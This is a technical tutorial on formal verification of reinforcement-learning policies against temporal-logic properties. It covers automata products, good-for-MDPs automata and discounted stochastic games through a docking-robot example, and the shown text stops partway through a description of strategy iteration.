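# Verifying temporal properties of reinforcement-learning policies with automata products and discounted games

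## Policies, endless behaviour and discounting

Reinforcement learning is a way of training an agent by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, receives a numerical reward after each step, and adjusts its policy (the rule by which it picks actions) to collect more reward. Formal verification is the branch of computer science concerned with proving that a system meets a precisely written requirement. People combine the two when they want to know, before deploying a trained policy, whether it will do what they intended.

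Many such requirements concern behaviour that never ends. For example, a robot should return to its dock again and again, and a controller should never let the pressure pass a limit. Computer scientists write these requirements in temporal logic and check them with automata. Reinforcement learning mostly uses discounted rewards, which count for less the later they arrive. Discounted rewards are easy to compute with and learn from, but they are not equivalent to requirements on endless behaviour, and researchers disagree about how to handle the difference.

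### Models, runs and policies

The usual model of the environment is a Markov decision process (MDP). It has a finite set of states, an initial state, a finite set of actions, and a function P that gives the probability P(s, a, s′) of moving from state s to state s′ under action a. The next state depends only on the current state and action. Verification also needs a labelling function, which assigns to each state the basic facts that hold there, such as "dock" or "battery low".

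In a small example, a robot starts in the state "out", where it can go fast or slow. If it goes fast, it docks with probability 0.9 and otherwise breaks. If it goes slow, it docks with probability 0.05 and otherwise stays out, where it can choose again. Once the robot is docked or broken, it stays that way for ever. Only the docked state carries the label "dock".

A run is an infinite sequence of states and actions that the model allows. In its most general form, a policy maps the whole history so far to a probability distribution over the next action. A memoryless policy depends only on the current state. A finite-memory policy lies between these two. *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives* (Kazemi, Perez and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a machine with finitely many memory states, a rule that updates the memory from each new label, and a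 rule that picks the action from the memory and the current state.

A policy sometimes needs memory. In their survey *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification*, Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues (2026) give the example of a robot that must keep visiting two offices for ever. Between the offices, the robot must either remember which one it visited last or choose at random. The docking robot does not have this problem, and two memoryless policies, always going slow and always going fast, are enough for most purposes. "Slow" and "fast" can therefore name the policies as well as the actions.

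Fixing a policy turns the MDP into a Markov chain. The probability of any finite beginning of a run is the product of its step probabilities. These products determine a unique probability measure on infinite runs, so we can ask how likely an infinite run is to have some property. Under the slow policy, for instance, the robot is still out after n steps with probability 0.95ⁿ.

### Properties of endless runs

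Linear temporal logic (LTL), which Amir Pnueli introduced in 1977, is the most common notation for such properties. Its formulas describe infinite sequences of labels and are built from these labels with "not", "and", "or" and two operators about time. The formula X φ ("next") holds at a position if φ holds one step later. The formula φ U ψ ("until") holds if ψ holds now or at some later position and φ holds at every position from now until just before that one.

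The other operators are abbreviations. F φ ("eventually") stands for "true U φ" and means that φ holds now or at some later time. G φ ("always") stands for "not F not φ" and means that φ holds now and at all later times. The formulas that matter most here nest these two operators. GF φ requires that, from every position, φ holds then or later, which amounts to φ holding infinitely often. FG φ requires that φ holds at every position from some point on.

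The differences show up on short patterns. Below, d marks a step with the label "dock" and a dot marks a step without it.

| Label sequence | F dock | G dock | GF dock | FG dock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| d d d d d d … (always d) | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| · · d d d d … (then always d) | yes | no | yes | yes |
| · d · d · d … (alternating for ever) | yes | no | yes | no |
| d d · · · · … (then never d) | yes | no | no | no |
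| · · · · · · … (never d) | no | no | no | no |

In the fourth row, the robot docks at once, stays for two steps, leaves and never comes back, so F dock holds and GF dock fails. Over the first two steps, this run looks the same as the one in the first row. No finite stretch of a run can show whether GF dock holds, because the property depends only on long-term behaviour.

A formula can combine several such requirements. Manganaris and colleagues' robot must visit both offices infinitely often and the break room at least once, and must never enter the conference room while it is occupied. In *Omega-Regular Objectives in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Hahn, Perez and colleagues (2018) give (FG goal) ∧ (G ¬trap) as a typical requirement, which means that the agent should eventually stay in the goal states forever and should never enter the trap states.

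An omega-regular property is any set of infinite label sequences that a finite automaton can recognise. Every LTL formula defines an omega-regular property, but some omega-regular properties cannot be expressed in LTL. One example is "the robot is docked at every second step, whatever it does in between". The automata also make these properties computable, since they turn a question about infinite runs into a question about reaching certain states.

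### How likely is the robot to keep docking?

The satisfaction probability of a policy is the probability that an infinite run under that policy has the property. This definition has no term for how soon anything happens.

The property for the docking robot is GF dock. In this model, F dock, GF dock and FG dock are equivalent because a docked robot stays docked. They differ in a model where the robot can leave the dock, as the table shows. The fast policy satisfies GF dock with probability 0.9. The slow policy fails only if the robot never docks. The probability of that is the limit of 0.95ⁿ, which is 0, so the slow policy satisfies GF dock with probability 1.

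A robot that goes slow for ten steps and then, if it has not docked, goes fast will dock with probability about 0.94. A robot that chooses between the two actions by tossing a fair coin at each step docks with probability about 0.905. Any policy that ever goes fast with positive probability docks with probability less than 1, so only always going slow achieves probability 1.

The slow policy needs 20 steps on average to dock, and its chance of having docked overtakes that of the fast policy only at the 45th step. Within ten steps it docks with a probability of only about 0.40, so fast is the better of the two policies for that deadline. Going slow for nine steps and then, if still not docked, fast on the tenth does better than either, with a probability of about 0.94. Docking by a deadline is a reasonable goal, but it is a different property from GF dock.

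Satisfying a formula "with probability 1" is weaker than satisfying it "on every run". Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini (2026), in *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies*, use the stricter definition for LTL checking: a policy violates a formula if at least one possible trajectory violates it. Under slow, the run that stays out forever is possible at every step, even though its total probability is 0. Slow therefore violates GF dock, as does every other policy for this robot. This definition suits deterministic systems, but in an environment with chance it can reject the best policy along with the bad ones, so the satisfaction probability is a more useful measure there.

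### The discount factor

De Alfaro, Henzinger and Majumdar (2003), in *Discounting the future in systems theory*, explain discounting by the value today of a unit payoff. The payoff is worth 1 if it comes today, γ if it comes tomorrow and γ² if it comes the day after, for some discount factor γ strictly between 0 and 1. (They write a where reinforcement learning writes γ.) If a run yields rewards r₀, r₁, r₂ and so on, its discounted return is

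r₀ + γ r₁ + γ² r₂ + …

and the value of a state is the expected return from that state onwards.

Discounting does several jobs at once. It encodes a preference for getting things sooner. It also keeps an infinite sum finite: if no reward is larger in size than R, then no return is larger than R/(1 − γ). And it makes the best values easy to compute. Bozkurt (2024), in *Toward Assured Autonomy with Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, states the equation that the optimal values v satisfy, which goes by the name of the Bellman optimality equation:

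v(s) = R(s) + γ maxₐ Σ P(s, a, s′) v(s′),

where R(s) is the reward in state s and the sum runs over all next states s′. Start from any guess for v, put it into the right-hand side, take the result as the new guess, and repeat. Each round multiplies the largest error by at most γ. With γ = 0.9 the guaranteed error halves in seven rounds. With γ = 0.999 it takes nearly seven hundred. This is one reason why Kazemi and colleagues complain about discount factors close to 1, which slow the learning down and can make it unstable.

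Discounting also helps learning. *Policy Synthesis and Reinforcement Learning for Discounted LTL* (Alur, Bastani and colleagues, 2023) points out that discounting gives payoffs in the distant future little influence on the total. If each reward is at most R in absolute value, all rewards from step t onwards contribute at most γᵗR/(1 − γ). A learner can therefore ignore the run from a large enough t onwards, with an error that can be bounded in advance.

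The discounted return depends almost entirely on the early part of a run, while GF dock depends entirely on the late part, so the policy with the best return may not be the one most likely to satisfy GF dock. This can happen for the docking robot if the discount is heavy enough.

Giving a reward of one for each step at the dock can also favour a policy that is less likely to satisfy GF dock. Hahn and colleagues explain why the frequency of reward is the wrong thing to measure, and their point also applies to a robot that can leave the dock and return. Suppose one policy is certain to visit the dock every ten steps, while another has a 0.5 probability of being there at every step and otherwise never visits. The second policy's expected long-run reward per step is five times as high (0.5 against 0.1), but it satisfies GF dock with probability 0.5, whereas the first satisfies it with probability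 1.

### Checking, planning and learning

Papers on this subject set out to do at least three different things, and they do not always keep them apart.

Checking takes a fixed, trained policy and determines whether it has the property, or with what probability. For the docking robot, a checker might receive the slow policy and confirm that it satisfies GF dock with probability 1. If the policy has finite memory and the model is known, this is a calculation on a finite Markov chain. Checking is difficult in practice because the policy is usually a large neural network and the environment has far too many states to list.

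Most mature tools for neural policies therefore check only one decision at a time. For example, they check whether the network can ever choose "forward" when an obstacle is straight ahead and sensor noise is bounded. Marzari and colleagues call this step-wise verification, and it needs no model of the environment. They note that a policy can look fine at every step and still fail over a long run as errors add up. Such checks cannot verify GF dock, because no single choice of slow or fast violates it. Whether it holds depends on where the choices lead, and determining that requires a model of the environment or samples from it.

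Planning means finding the best policy for a known model. Given the numbers 0.9 and 0.05, the planner computes that slow is optimal. For any LTL formula and any finite MDP, some finite-memory policy achieves the highest possible satisfaction probability, and algorithms can find it. Researchers in formal methods often call this task synthesis.

A reinforcement learner also looks for the best policy, but it isn't given the transition probabilities. In *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning*, Alur, Bansal and colleagues (2021) assume that the learner knows the states and actions and has a simulator, which may be the real robot. The simulator's "step" function takes an action and returns a sampled next state, and its "reset" function puts the system back in its initial state. After each step or reset, the learner outputs its current best guess at a policy. Model-based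 learners estimate the transition probabilities and then plan with the estimates, while model-free learners, such as Q-learning, learn the values of actions directly.

The reset assumption matters in practice because a learner that tries the fast action on a physical robot will break it one time in ten, and someone must then replace the robot. Kazemi and colleagues drop the reset and study an agent that learns in a single uninterrupted run, but they need other assumptions about the environment to do so.

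The terminology does not clearly distinguish these tasks. Bozkurt, for example, uses the term "controller synthesis" for an MDP whose transition probabilities are fully unknown, which makes it a learning problem. The distinction matters because the answer can be positive for one task and negative for another.

Suppose a learner has gone slow a hundred times and the robot has never docked. If slow never works, fast is the best policy and succeeds with probability 0.9. If slow works once in a million steps, slow is the best policy and eventually succeeds with probability 1. A planner that knows how often slow works can choose the best policy in either case. A learner cannot name in advance a number of trials that would distinguish the two cases, unless it knows something about how small the probabilities can be.

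This is why there are two levels of guarantee for learning. A learner converges asymptotically if, with probability 1, the satisfaction probabilities of its successive policies tend to the best achievable probability. A PAC ("probably approximately correct") guarantee is stronger in practice, because it means that the learner finds a nearly optimal policy, with high probability, after a number of samples that can be stated in advance. For LTL in general, no algorithm can give a PAC guarantee without further information about the MDP. *Reinforcement Learning for Reachability* (Palasamudram, Svoboda and colleagues, 2026) notes that knowing p_min, the smallest nonzero transition probability (0.05 for the docking robot), is sufficient.

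### Three positions on discounting

What, then, should one do with the discount when the property is about endless behaviour? The literature contains three answers.

- Discounting is a method for solving the undiscounted property, and its answer becomes correct as the discount factor, or a probability parameter that does the same work, approaches 1; Hahn and colleagues and Bozkurt take this view.
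- Discounting belongs to the meaning of the property itself, so that early success counts for more than late success and a distant failure for less than a near one; De Alfaro and colleagues proposed this in 2003, and Almagor, Boker and Kupferman (2014), in *Discounting in LTL*, Littman and colleagues (2017), in *Environment-Independent Task Specifications via GLTL*, and Alur and colleagues in their 2023 paper developed logics along these lines.
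- Discounting should make way for an objective that fits endless behaviour better, whether long-run average reward, as Kazemi and colleagues and Le, Wagner and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives*, propose, or the probability of reaching a target, which Palasamudram and colleagues optimise directly.

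## Turning an omega-regular property into a reachability question

Whatever one's position on discounting, one needs the undiscounted answer, which can be computed exactly for a finite MDP with known transition probabilities. *Model Checking Linear-Time Properties of Probabilistic Systems* (Baier, Größer and Ciesinski, 2009) describes the usual method, which is to translate the property into an automaton, combine the automaton with the MDP, and compute the best probability of reaching a target in the combined model.

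### From property to automaton to product

A Büchi automaton for GF dock needs only two states, the initial state q₀ and the accepting state q₁. It reads the labels of a run one at a time, and is in q₁ after a label with "dock" and in q₀ after any other label. It visits q₁ infinitely often, and therefore accepts, exactly when "dock" occurs infinitely often. The automaton is deterministic because the current state and label determine the next state.

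The product pairs each state of the MDP with each state of the automaton. When the agent takes action a in the pair (s, q), the environment moves to s′ with the usual probability P(s, a, s′), while the automaton reads the label of s and moves to its next state. *On Good-for-MDPs Automata* (Schewe, Tang and Zhanabekova, 2022) uses this convention. Other papers put the labels on transitions, which can shift acceptance by a step but doesn't change any probability.

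The docking robot has three states and the automaton has two, so the product has six. In the table, a docked or broken robot has only one action, "stay".

| Product state | Reachable from the start? | Next states |
|---|---|---|
| (out, q₀), the start | yes | fast: (docked, q₀) with 0.9, (broken, q₀) with 0.1; slow: (docked, q₀) with 0.05, (out, q₀) with 0.95 |
| (docked, q₀) | yes | stay: (docked, q₁) |
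| (docked, q₁), accepting | yes | stay: (docked, q₁) |
| (broken, q₀) | yes | stay: (broken, q₀) |
| (out, q₁), accepting | no | the same as from (out, q₀) |
| (broken, q₁), accepting | no | stay: (broken, q₀) |

Each run of the robot corresponds to exactly one run of the product, with the same probability. The robot's run satisfies GF dock if and only if the product run visits an accepting state infinitely often.

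For GF dock, the automaton does little more than copy the labels. For the robot that must keep visiting two offices forever, the automaton can track which office is next, using one state for each, and it accepts whenever the robot completes a round. The robot needs this memory. A memoryless policy on the product is a finite-memory policy on the original MDP, with the automaton state as its memory.

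A learner can also use the product without knowing any transition probabilities. It runs the simulator, observes the labels, and updates the automaton state as it goes.

### Where infinite runs end up

An end component is a set of states and actions in which the agent can stay forever and get from any state to any other. No action in the set can lead outside it. The reachable part of the docking product has two end components, (docked, q₁) and (broken, q₀), each with the action "stay". The start state with the slow action is not an end component, because slow leaves that state with probability 0.05.

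An end component is accepting if it contains an accepting state. The maximum probability of satisfying the property then equals the maximum probability of reaching an accepting end component. The proof shows the two inequalities separately.

Suppose that the agent has reached an accepting end component. It can now pick at random among the component's actions. From every state there is some positive chance of getting to the accepting state within a fixed number of steps, and the agent has infinitely many attempts. It therefore visits the accepting state infinitely often with probability 1. (Merely staying in the component may not be enough, since the agent might circle in a part of it without accepting states.)

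A policy can satisfy the property only by reaching an accepting end component. If a run takes the same action in the same state infinitely often, with probability 1 every possible outcome of that action occurs infinitely often. So under any policy, the states and actions that recur infinitely often form an end component. If one of those states is accepting, so is the component.

What remains is a reachability problem. Let x be the best probability of reaching (docked, q₁) from the start. From (docked, q₀) the robot gets there for certain and from (broken, q₀) it never does, so

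x = max(0.9, 0.05 + 0.95x),

where the first entry belongs to fast and the second to slow. The only solution is x = 1, and slow achieves it.

One can also find the solution by iterating from x = 0, which gives 0.9, 0.905, 0.90975 and so on. The n-th value is the best probability of docking within n steps, so the tenth is the robot's 0.94 for a deadline of ten steps. The distance to 1 shrinks by a factor of 0.95 per round. Unlike a discount factor, this 0.95 comes from the model, so one cannot tell in advance how many rounds are enough without knowing something about the transition probabilities.

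The equation can have more than one solution when the model has other end components. Suppose that slow never docks the robot. The equation becomes x = max(0.9, x), which every number from 0.9 to 1 solves. The right answer is the least solution, 0.9. De Alfaro, in *Quantitative Verification and Control via the Mu-Calculus*, obtains it by starting the iteration from 1 on the target and 0 everywhere else. The spurious solutions arise because the start state with the slow action has become an end component of its own, in which the robot can postpone the decision forever. To compute upper bounds on x as well, an algorithm can merge each such end component into a single state and keep only the actions that leave it, as Palasamudram and colleagues do.

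### Checking a fixed policy

Once a policy with finite memory is fixed, no choices remain, so the product of the environment, the policy's memory and the automaton is a Markov chain. This makes the calculation simpler.

End components become bottom strongly connected components, sets of states that can all reach one another but can't reach any state outside the set. Etessami's *Analysis of Probabilistic Processes and Automata Theory* explains that a run of a finite Markov chain eventually enters one of these components with probability 1. Once inside, the run visits every state of the component infinitely often, again with probability 1. It therefore satisfies the property with probability 1 if the component contains an accepting state, and with probability 0 otherwise.

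The satisfaction probability x solves a linear system. It is 1 in the accepting components and 0 in every state that cannot reach one. In each remaining state, x is the average of its values in the next states, weighted by the transition probabilities.

Suppose the robot tosses a fair coin at every step to choose between fast and slow. In one step from the start, it docks with probability 0.475, breaks with probability 0.05 and stays out with probability 0.475. If x is the probability that it eventually docks, the system of equations reduces to x = 0.475 + 0.475x, which gives x ≈ 0.905.

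The robot that goes slow for ten steps and then fast has a counter from 0 to 10 as its memory, so it is out in eleven product states. The value at count 10 is 0.9, and the value at each earlier count k is xₖ = 0.05 + 0.95xₖ₊₁. Working backwards gives x₀ ≈ 0.94.

### Why the kind of automaton matters

GF dock was easy to handle because it has a deterministic Büchi automaton. Many properties have none, and such properties come up even when the original requirement is as simple as GF dock.

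Baier and colleagues point out that verification often concerns the worst case over all choices in the MDP, for example because some choices belong to an environment that nobody controls. The lowest probability of a property is 1 minus the highest probability of its negation. The negation of GF dock is FG ¬dock ("from some point on, never at the dock"), so computing the worst-case probability of GF dock requires an automaton for a property of the form FG p.

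No deterministic Büchi automaton recognises FG p. If one did, it would accept the sequence in which p holds at every step, so it would visit an accepting state after finitely many steps. We then insert one step without p and continue with p only. The new sequence still satisfies FG p, so the automaton must visit an accepting state again after the inserted step. We repeat this forever. Because the automaton is deterministic, later insertions do not change the states it has already visited. In the resulting sequence p fails infinitely often, but the automaton still visits accepting states infinitely often, so it accepts a sequence that violates FG p.

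This difficulty has two solutions. The first keeps the automaton deterministic and uses a richer acceptance condition. A Rabin automaton has a list of pairs (B, G) and accepts a run if, for at least one pair, the run meets B only finitely often and G infinitely often. A single pair is enough for FG p, with the steps where p fails in B and the steps where p holds in G. A parity automaton can also express FG p, by giving priority 1 to steps where p fails and priority 0 to steps where p holds. The highest priority seen infinitely often is then even exactly when FG p holds. Every omega-regular property has a deterministic Rabin automaton and a deterministic parity automaton.

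The search for accepting end components takes more steps with a Rabin condition. For each pair of state sets B and G, the planner removes B from the product, finds the end components in what remains, and keeps those that contain a state in G. The target is the union of the components kept for all pairs.

Taking the union before maximising is important because a learner that rewards one Rabin pair chosen in advance can miss a perfect policy. Hahn and colleagues (2018) give an example with four cells in a square. The robot starts in one corner, the two neighbouring cells are goals, and the opposite corner is forbidden. In each cell the robot can rest or go, which takes it to one of the two neighbouring cells at random. The property requires the robot to settle in either goal and never enter the forbidden cell. If the robot goes once and then rests, it succeeds with probability 1. However, each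 goal has its own Rabin pair, and a robot that aims for only one goal must leave the other whenever it lands there, risking the forbidden cell each time. If both moves are equally likely, its best probability of success is 2/3, whichever goal it aims for.

### Leaving the choices to the agent

The other option is to keep the simple Büchi condition and make the automaton nondeterministic. For FG p, the automaton starts in a waiting state, where it can read anything. On reading p, it may wait or jump to a committed state. The committed state is accepting, but the first step without p leads to a dead end. If a sequence satisfies FG p, jumping once p holds at every remaining step gives an accepting run. Otherwise, every jump eventually leads to the dead end.

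In the product, we can let the agent decide when to jump by making the jump an extra action. Because the agent can see the state of the environment, it can wait to jump until it has reached an end component in which p can hold forever. Leaving the decision to the agent therefore does not lower the maximum probability of satisfying the property.

This automaton is limit-deterministic, meaning it has no choices left after an accepting transition. Every omega-regular property has a limit-deterministic Büchi automaton. Hahn and colleagues use a construction from *Lazy Probabilistic Model Checking without Determinisation* (2013), in which the agent guesses once, choosing the state from which to begin tracking a nondeterministic Büchi automaton. From then on, the new automaton keeps a set S of states that the original could be in, and a subset S′ of those it could have reached through an accepting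 transition since S′ was last emptied. When S′ grows to equal S, the new automaton accepts and empties S′. Each original state is in neither set, in S only, or in both, so n original states give at most 3ⁿ combinations.

Not every automaton with choices is safe to use in this way. Schewe and colleagues give a small example in which the product yields the wrong probability. A Markov chain starts in a state labelled a and moves once, to a state labelled either a or b, where it stays for ever. One move has probability 2/3 and the other 1/3. The automaton accepts exactly two sequences, "a for ever" and "a, then b for ever". Every run of the chain produces one of them, so the true probability of acceptance is 1. But the automaton must choose between the two continuations when it reads the first a, before the chain has moved. The best choice is right with probability 2/3, so the product gives 2/3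 instead of 1.

*Good-for-MDPs Automata for Probabilistic Analysis and Reinforcement Learning* (Hahn, Perez and colleagues, 2019) describes a worse case, an automaton that accepts all sequences of a and b but has to guess each letter before it arrives. On a sequence of fair coin tosses, the true probability is again 1, but the product gives 0.

An unsuitable automaton can make the product underestimate the best satisfaction probability but never overestimate it, because an accepting run exists only if the sequence has the property. If the automaton describes good behaviour, an underestimate only makes a planner too pessimistic. But verifiers often build the automaton for bad behaviour and compute the highest probability of that behaviour. An underestimate is then dangerous, because the system looks safer than it is.

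In the 2019 paper, Hahn and colleagues introduced the term "good for MDPs" for automata that avoid the error. An automaton is good for MDPs if, in every finite MDP, the highest probability of an accepting run in the product equals the highest probability of satisfying the property. Deterministic automata meet this condition, as do limit-deterministic automata from the usual constructions.

The same paper adds "slim" automata, which offer at most two next states. This restriction makes little difference to a planner, which works backwards from the target and so identifies the right choice immediately. A learner has to try the choices one by one, and a limit-deterministic automaton can offer exponentially many at the jump, with no way to correct a wrong one. In the paper's experiments, learning benefited from automata that made wrong choices less likely and easier to correct.

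Schewe and colleagues show that deciding whether a given automaton is good for MDPs can be done in exponential time and is PSPACE-hard (at least as hard as every problem solvable with a polynomial amount of memory). Most people will prefer a construction that guarantees the property. Good-for-MDPs automata can be much smaller than deterministic ones. Schewe and colleagues describe a family of them with n + 2 states for which the smallest equivalent deterministic Büchi automaton has at least 2ⁿ⁻¹ states. For n = 20, that is 22 states against more than half a million.

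### Why an opponent demands more than chance

If another player makes some of the moves and wants the property to fail, an automaton that is good for MDPs may no longer be sufficient.

Suppose somebody may unplug a docked robot at most once. If this happens, the robot leaves the dock, then returns and stays there forever. Every run satisfies FG dock, whether or not anyone unplugs the robot. This example uses the automaton with the jump.

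If unplugging happens by chance, say with probability 0.01 at each step, it will happen eventually with probability 1. The agent waits until the robot has returned and then jumps. The product gives the correct answer, 1.

An opponent who decides when to unplug the robot can wait for the agent to jump. If the agent jumps before the robot has been unplugged, the opponent then unplugs it and the automaton goes to the dead end. If the agent keeps waiting, the opponent does nothing and the automaton never accepts. The agent therefore loses the product game even though every run satisfies the property.

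Hahn and colleagues describe the MDP case as a game against "blind nature", whose random moves do not depend on what the agent has guessed. A run of a finite MDP eventually stays in an end component, where the same states and choices recur, so the agent can take as long as it needs to guess correctly. An opponent, by contrast, can exploit a single bad guess at once, leaving the agent unable to recover.

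De Alfaro encounters a similar problem with formulas instead of automata. One natural way to write FG p is "reach, after finitely many steps, a state from which p can hold for ever". This is correct on a single sequence, but on a game it can miss states from which the player can ensure FG p. The robot above is an example, because the opponent can keep it for ever in a state from which p can still fail.

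Games therefore need automata that are "good for games". To test an automaton for this property, one player picks letters one at a time, and a second player answers each with a move of the automaton. The automaton passes if the second player can always produce an accepting run when the letters form a sequence it accepts. Deterministic automata pass trivially. But good-for-games Büchi automata cannot recognise all omega-regular properties, so games usually need deterministic parity automata, whose products are parity games.

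| Automaton | Recognises FG p? | Correct against chance? | Correct against an opponent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deterministic Büchi | no | yes | yes |
| Deterministic Rabin or parity | yes | yes | yes |
| Limit-deterministic Büchi | yes | yes, from the usual constructions | not in general |
| Good-for-MDPs Büchi | yes | yes, by definition | not in general |
| Unrestricted nondeterministic Büchi | yes | not in general | not in general |

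### What the computation costs

An LTL formula of length n has a nondeterministic Büchi automaton with at most 2^O(n) states. Making the automaton deterministic can increase its size exponentially again, so the deterministic automaton's size may be doubly exponential in n. The remaining computation is polynomial in the size of the product.

No algorithm can avoid the double exponential in general. Courcoubetis and Yannakakis proved in *The Complexity of Probabilistic Verification* (1995) that the problem is complete for 2EXPTIME, the class of problems solvable in doubly exponential time. Their algorithm takes doubly exponential time in the size of the formula but only quadratic time in the size of the model. The lower bound has little to do with the particular probabilities in the model. In *Complexity of Model Checking MDPs against LTL Specifications* (2017), Kini and Viswanathan note that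 their own lower bounds for fragments of LTL hold even when the question is only whether some policy satisfies the formula with probability 1.

Kini and Viswanathan consider formulas built from "eventually", "always", "and" and "or", without "next" or "until". Deciding whether some policy satisfies such a formula with at least a given probability is still 2EXPTIME-complete, but deciding whether some policy satisfies it with positive probability is only NP-complete.

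Checking a fixed policy also takes less computation than finding the best one. For a Markov chain, Courcoubetis and Yannakakis give an algorithm that decides whether the formula holds with probability 1. It runs in time linear in the chain and singly exponential in the formula, and they also show that polynomial memory is enough. *Linear-Time Model Checking Branching Processes* (2021) recounts how to reach the same bound with unambiguous Büchi automata, which have at most one accepting run on each sequence. For MDPs, making the automaton deterministic is already optimal.

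The double exponential is only a worst case in the length of the formula, and people tend to write short formulas. In the 21 benchmark problems of the 2018 paper by Hahn and colleagues, one automaton has 25 states and the rest have at most nine. With formulas like these, the size of the environment is the more likely obstacle.

### Possible transitions and their probabilities

From some product states, there is a policy that satisfies the property with probability 1. For the docking robot, these states include the start, since choosing slow always works eventually. Palasamudram and colleagues stress that the set of these states depends only on which transitions are possible, and that fast graph algorithms can compute it. The transition probabilities matter only for states outside the set, where the best probability of satisfying the property is the best probability of reaching the set.

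If slow docks the robot with probability one in a million instead of 0.05, the start still belongs to the set. A verifier who has estimated the probabilities badly can still be right about what is achievable with probability 1, as long as the model has exactly the right transitions.

That proviso is demanding. If the one in a million is actually zero, the best achievable probability is the fast policy's 0.9. A transition missing from the model can change the result even more. Suppose a docked robot breaks down with probability one in a million at each step. Then (docked, q₁) is no longer an end component, because "stay" can lead out of it. The robot will eventually break, so the probability of GF dock is 0 under every policy, even though the chance of a breakdown in the first thousand steps is at most one in a thousand.

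Unlike a planner, which is given the list of possible transitions, a learner has to discover them from samples. It needs a lower bound on their probabilities, such as p_min, to determine when it has enough samples. If every possible outcome of an action has probability at least 0.05, 90 attempts will reveal any particular outcome with more than 99% probability. If the bound is one in a million, the same confidence takes about 4.6 million attempts.

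Even a model-based learner that knows p_min must learn and store the MDP's transition structure to detect the accepting components. Bozkurt objects to model-based methods because this can take a great deal of memory. Model-free methods instead attach rewards to the accepting transitions of the product, without searching for components.

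## Discounted games and how they are solved

The reachability equation of the product can have spurious solutions, and iterating it can take an unknown number of rounds. Adding a discount factor removes both problems, even when an opponent makes some of the moves, but it changes the value being computed. For a long-run property, the discount factor may have to be extremely close to 1 for the discounted value to give the right answer.

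### Two players and one discounted sum

A discounted game has a finite set of states, a discount factor γ and two players. Max tries to maximize the discounted sum of rewards, and Min tries to minimize it. In a turn-based game, each state belongs to one player, who picks the action there. The action determines the reward and the probability of each next state. *Strategy iteration is strongly polynomial for 2-player turn-based stochastic games* (Hansen, Miltersen and Zwick, 2010) uses this model with costs in place of rewards. An MDP is the special case in which only one player ever has a choice.

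In a concurrent game, both players pick an action at the same time, and the reward and the next state depend on both actions. Lloyd Shapley introduced discounted stochastic games in this form in 1953.

Dohmen and Trivedi (2021), in *Discounting the Past*, explain discounting as a chance of stopping. The game halts with probability 1 − γ at each step, so a reward at step t has weight γᵗ, the probability that the game is still running.

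The value of a state is the highest expected sum that Max can guarantee from there, whatever Min does. It is also the lowest expected sum to which Min can hold Max. In a turn-based game, both players have optimal strategies that are memoryless and deterministic. In a concurrent game, memoryless strategies still suffice, but the players may have to randomise, as in rock-paper-scissors.

### Shapley's operator and value iteration

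Let v be a guess at the values of all states. Shapley's operator T turns it into a new guess. In a turn-based game,

(Tv)(s) = maxₐ [ r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s, a, s′) v(s′) ]

if s belongs to Max, with a minimum in place of the maximum if s belongs to Min. This is the right-hand side of the Bellman equation with an opponent added.

In a concurrent game, each state has a matrix with a row for each action of Max and a column for each action of Min. The entry for actions a and b is r(s, a, b) + γ Σ P(s, a, b, s′) v(s′). The new guess (Tv)(s) is the value of this matrix as a one-shot game, which is the highest average payoff Max can guarantee by choosing a row at random with suitable probabilities.

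The operator brings any two guesses closer together. Suppose that u and v differ by at most d in every state. Their averages over the next states also differ by at most d, since the probabilities add up to 1, so the expression in brackets changes by at most γd for every action. If every option changes by at most γd, so does the best option, and so does the worst. In the matrix game, Max can keep the same row probabilities, and the guaranteed average falls by at most γd. Therefore

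maxₛ |(Tu)(s) − (Tv)(s)| ≤ γ maxₛ |u(s) − v(s)|.

T therefore has only one fixed point, because the distance between two fixed points would be at most γ times itself. This fixed point, v*, is the value of the game. If Max always plays the best choice with respect to v*, the expected sum is at least v*, and if Min does the same, it is at most v*.

Discounting rules out the spurious solutions. For the robot whose slow action never docks it, the discounted equation x = γ max(0.9, x) has the single solution 0.9γ.

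Value iteration applies T again and again. After k sweeps, the error is at most γᵏ times the initial error. If all values lie between 0 and 1 and the first guess does too, the initial error is at most 1, so the error after k sweeps is at most γᵏ. For γ = 0.99 and a permitted error of 0.01, we need

k ≥ ln 0.01 / ln 0.99 ≈ 458.2,

which means 459 sweeps. This number does not depend on the size of the game or on its transition probabilities.

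Programs often stop when a sweep changes the values only slightly, but the error can still be large. If the last sweep changed no value by more than δ, the inequality above guarantees only that the remaining error is at most γδ/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.99 this bound is 99δ, so after a last change of 0.01 the error could be as large as 0.99. To guarantee an error of at most 0.01, the program must continue until the changes are about 0.0001.

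### The docking robot with an opponent

The discounted reachability value counts γᵗ for a run that first reaches the target at step t, and 0 for a run that never does. We can write this as a discounted sum by giving a reward of 1 − γ for every step at the target, since the discounted rewards from step t onwards add up to γᵗ.

Suppose that the robot always goes slow and docks with probability q at each attempt. One step later it has either docked or is back in the same situation, so its value x satisfies

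x = γ(q + (1 − q)x), which gives x = γq / (1 − γ(1 − q)).

For q = 0.05 and γ = 0.99, slow has a discounted value of about 0.83. This would be the robot's chance of docking first if it had a 0.01 probability of being switched off at each step. Slow still satisfies GF dock with probability 1. Fast has a discounted value of 0.99 × 0.9 ≈ 0.89, so it beats slow at this discount factor, but not when γ is close enough to 1.

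Now suppose that slow is the only action and that an opponent can lower its chance of success to 0.02 at any step, say by wetting the floor. The state "out" now belongs to the opponent, who has two actions there:

x = γ min(0.05 + 0.95x, 0.02 + 0.98x).

Both entries have the form x + q(1 − x), which increases with q because x is less than 1. The minimum is the entry with q = 0.02, so the formula gives a value of about 0.66. An opponent who could choose any q between 0.02 and 0.05 would also choose 0.02.

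The satisfaction probability is still 1, because every attempt succeeds with probability at least 0.02 whatever the opponent does. The discounted value falls only because docking now takes 50 steps on average instead of 20. If the opponent could lower q to 0, both numbers would be 0.

Starting from 0, value iteration comes within 0.01 of the answer after 139 sweeps. This is fewer than the 459 sweeps that are enough for every game with this discount factor and values between 0 and 1, because each sweep here multiplies the error by 0.99 × 0.98.

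### Strategy iteration

Value iteration approaches the values but need not reach them exactly. Strategy iteration finds an optimal pair of strategies after finitely many rounds. It starts from any memoryless strategy for Min and repeats three steps:

1. Compute Max's best reply to Min's current strategy.
2. Solve a system of linear equations for the values under these two strategies.
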